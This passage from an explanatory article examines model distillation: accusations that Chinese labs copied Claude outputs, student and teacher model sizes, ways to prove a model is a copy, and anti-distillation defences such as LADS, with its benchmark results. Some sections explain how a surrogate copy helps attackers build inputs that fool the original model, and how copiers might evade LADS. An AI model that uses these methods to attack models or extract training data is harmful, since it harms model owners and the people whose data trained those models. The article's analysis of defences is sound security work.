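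The number of tokens gives a rough idea of what copying could have contributed. Lambert estimated in February that Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges and MiniMax's 13 million came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. The comparable fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion, so the exchanges were enough to improve the later stages of a model's training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. These figures cover only the use of Claude that Anthropic detected, and a token count doesn't show how much of the text was useful.

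The advisory also claims that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, which came out in mid-July. When US officials first made this accusation, experts quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, said it lacked evidence. Anthropic announced Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3 came out, although a Moonshot employee counted from 1 July and joked that the company must have trained K3 in 15 days. Five weeks is very little time to train such a large model from the start, but it might be enough to add some text near the end of training. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert judges that Fable 5, as a teacher, probably had no effect on K3.

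Some dates in the advisory don't fit together. It says that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources, and those came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Later versions of those models could have used the newer sources, but not within the stated period. The mismatch is a reason to be cautious about the advisory's account of which model learned from which, though the copying may still have happened.

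The evidence that the companies collected a lot of text is stronger than the evidence that this text was the main cause of their progress. The loss from copying has not kept rivals far behind, though. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Either copying produced most of that progress despite the loss, or the companies' own work did and they had less need to copy.

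### How large are the students?

The accused companies' main models are very large. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. But some documented student models are much smaller. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model to build 10,750 training examples for Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion parameters.

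The largest students are mixture-of-experts models, which divide much of the network into sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts K3's active parameters at 104 billion, about one twenty-seventh of the total. It is unclear whether the active or total parameter count better reflects the model's capacity. The total seems to be the better guide to knowledge of rare facts, but reasoning may be different.

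The teachers' sizes are mostly unknown. One method estimates a closed model's size from how well it answers questions about obscure facts, and it originally put GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* reanalysed the data, corrected the scoring and removed ambiguous questions, which lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Bojie Li, who created the method, agreed that it cannot yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. GPT-5.5 would be about three and a half times the size of K3 by the original estimate, but only a little over half its size by the corrected one.

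Some teachers are certainly smaller than their students. The advisory's list of models that Moonshot used includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model with about 20 billion parameters. Lambert adds that a smaller model is often the best teacher for fine-tuning on reasoning, so the accused companies may not have needed the strongest American models.

The published capacity-gap rules cannot show how much the loss limited these companies. A teacher three and a half times the student's size would be too large under the rule of Zhang and colleagues but too small under the fit by Busbridge and colleagues. Both studies trained students on probabilities, and K3 is more than 200 times as large as any of their students. When a company also does its own pretraining and reinforcement learning, its model is in a very different position from a student that learns only from a teacher.

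A capacity gap would show whether a stronger teacher makes a student worse, but the dispute is about how much the student gained from having the teacher at all. Measuring that gain would require a baseline of the same size, such as a second K3 trained in the same way without any output from American models. Moonshot acknowledges on its Kimi website that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol overall, but that could be true whether distillation helped K3 a lot, a little or not at all.

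### Studying the original through a copy

Some people copy a model to find inputs that fool the original. They use the copy's weights to work out small changes to an input that make the copy give a wrong answer, then try the altered input on the original. This works when both networks share a weakness, so the copy's fidelity on unusual inputs matters more than its accuracy. Attacks generally carry over best between similar networks, but they often work between different architectures too. A larger copy isn't always better, because changes found with a simpler network can fool many models.

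An unreliable surrogate can still be useful here because the attacker can test each finding on the target. If only one altered input in five works on the target, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 works is about 99%. Low fidelity therefore mostly increases the number of queries the attacker needs.

Using a surrogate to learn about the target's training data is harder than using it to fool the target. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to tell whether a particular record, such as a patient's scan, was in the training set. Models are often more confident about examples they were trained on, but a surrogate may never have been trained on the record, in which case any evidence has to come through the target's outputs. A small surrogate is likely to lose more of that evidence. The attacker also can't easily check the result against the target. The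 loss therefore probably protects training data better than it protects against attacks that fool the model.

### Proving that a model is a copy

An owner who cannot prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. A smaller copy reproduces less of the original's behaviour. This could weaken the evidence, though how much depends on the test.

A fingerprint test uses inputs on which the original gives unusual answers, such as particular mistakes, and checks whether a suspect model gives the same ones. Let $p$ be the share of these mistakes that an unrelated model would repeat by chance, and $d$ how much higher the share is for a copy. For the copy to score three standard errors above the chance level, the owner needs about

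$$n=\frac{9\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

test questions. In the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, a surrogate of the target's size repeated 51% of a pretrained target's errors, and two smaller ones repeated 44%. If an unrelated model repeated 30% (an invented figure, because the experiment had no such control), the owner would need about 43 questions to identify the large copy and 96 to identify a small one. A change of architecture weakens the signal, but the owner can make up for it with more questions.

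The owner also has to know how often an unrelated model would match the original's answers by chance, a rate that varies between models. Before accusing anyone, the owner can train copies with several architectures, along with some unrelated models, and keep only the questions on which the copies repeat the original's answer and the unrelated models do not. Without such controls, the owner could mistake an independent model for a copy because the same inputs are hard for both.

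A watermark is a hidden pattern that the owner adds to the model's outputs, such as a slight preference for certain words. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which students fine-tuned on watermarked text kept traces of the pattern that a statistical test could detect, even when only a small part of the training text was watermarked. The pattern is in the text, so a student can learn it without sharing the teacher's architecture. It may also survive in small students, since they seem to pick up a teacher's phrases more easily than its abilities. But most watermarks slightly change the outputs for everyone, and they don't stop the student from improving.

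Text can also carry an accidental mark of its source. Some Chinese models produce text identifying themselves as Claude, and Lambert attributes this to training on Claude's text. These outputs are evidence that such text was in the training data, but not of how much it contributed to the models' abilities. Some of that text could also have come from public web pages.

Dataset inference looks for signs of the owner's private training data in a suspect model. The owner checks whether the model's confidence on those examples differs consistently from its confidence on similar examples never used for training. The method doesn't depend on a particular architecture, but the difference may be smaller in a small copy if the copy fits its training examples less closely. A small student did fit them less closely in one of Nagarajan and colleagues' experiments. A smaller difference takes more examples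 to detect, and the owner must have kept some suitable examples out of training.

### Defences that enlarge the loss

Owners can also try to make copies worse, for example by hiding a model's reasoning so that a student model can train only on the final answers. Lambert suggests that Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning partly for this reason. Hiding the reasoning also takes away one way for users to check the model's work.

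Other defences change the outputs. Diao and colleagues describe one that alters a classifier's probabilities to mislead the copy's training, and another that gives wrong answers to queries unlike the owner's data. A third retrains the model to give all wrong classes equal probabilities. Li and colleagues' temperature correction could not undo this, because no temperature can separate probabilities that are exactly equal. For language models, one method favours tokens that are likely to increase a student's error. All these changes can make the answers worse for honest users too.

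The advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their responses only when they suspect distillation. That would limit the harm to other users, but it requires companies to identify copiers correctly. The exchanges that Anthropic reported average fewer than 700 per account, which may look like ordinary use. The advisory also warns that the accused companies check the quality of what they collect to spot such defences.

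Diao and colleagues propose a method, LADS, that doesn't require the owner to identify anyone. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and a number called a seed determines the random choices. LADS sorts queries into groups by meaning, then sets the seed from the query's group and the number of queries the account has made in that group.

Suppose 50 accounts each send questions about the same kind of equation. The first question from every account gets the same seed, so the answers are likely to be similar, or identical if the wording is the same. All the second questions share a different seed. The answers within each account vary as much as usual, but the pooled answers from all 50 accounts contain many near-duplicates.

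In a simplified case, the model takes no queries and just produces samples. A copier with $K$ accounts that each collect $T$ samples would normally have $KT$ independent examples, and the bound on the gap between training and test error would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$. Under LADS, all the accounts receive the same $T$ samples, so the bound shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. With 50 accounts, this makes the bound about seven times as large. LADS therefore increases the student's estimation error without changing its capacity.

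Diao and colleagues tested LADS with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and students of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The teacher answered ten versions of each training question. To imitate imperfect sorting, questions in the same group shared a seed 70% of the time.

| Test | Student | Before distillation | Ordinary answers | Answers under LADS | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
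| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.59% | 73.39% | 62.72% | 64% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.70% | 73.16% | 60.13% | 74% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.54% | 28.18% | 22.47% | 61% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.20% | 32.66% | 27.57% | 81% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.70% | 71.95% | 65.20% | 56% |

(The paper's text gives smaller gains on GSM8K under LADS than its table does. The figures here follow the table, whose gains match its accuracies.)

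LADS lowered every student's score by 5 to 13 points, but all of them still scored much higher than before distillation, so copying remained worthwhile. The HumanEval result is the least certain because that test has only 164 problems, and the difference amounts to 11 of them.

In the image experiments, a 31-million-parameter student learned from a million pictures collected through 50 simulated accounts. Diao and colleagues used a score called FID to measure how far the student's pictures differed from real ones, where lower is better. With a 777-million-parameter teacher, the student's FID was 8.5 without the defence and 29.8 with the defence at full strength. At full strength, the student fitted its training pictures closely but did badly on new ones, as expected with too few distinct examples. When only 70% of the randomness was shared and 70% of queries went to the right group, FID rose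 only to 9.2, so the defence needs strong sharing and accurate sorting to work well on images.

The experiments don't show whether LADS hurts small copies more than large ones, because the image student was always the same size and the language students were all nearly the same size. In the extraction experiments with few queries, the larger of two pretrained surrogates did slightly worse, so reducing the variety of examples might hurt large copies more.

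For someone with one account, the quality and variety of answers stay the same, which is why Diao and colleagues call the method lossless. They acknowledge that groups with many accounts, such as universities running large evaluations, would see less variety, and they recommend separate access for them. Their definition does not account for answers becoming less varied across users. Two students who each ask for an essay on the same topic, for example, could receive the same one.

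A copier can also adapt. Diao and colleagues note that someone who worked out the groups could send all the similar questions through one account, or reword them so that they fall into different groups. They consider this difficult, but it may be enough to give each account its own topics, so that few accounts send similar questions, which doesn't require knowing the exact groups. LADS is also weaker against someone who copies general ability, because the questions then cover many more groups and the accounts overlap less.
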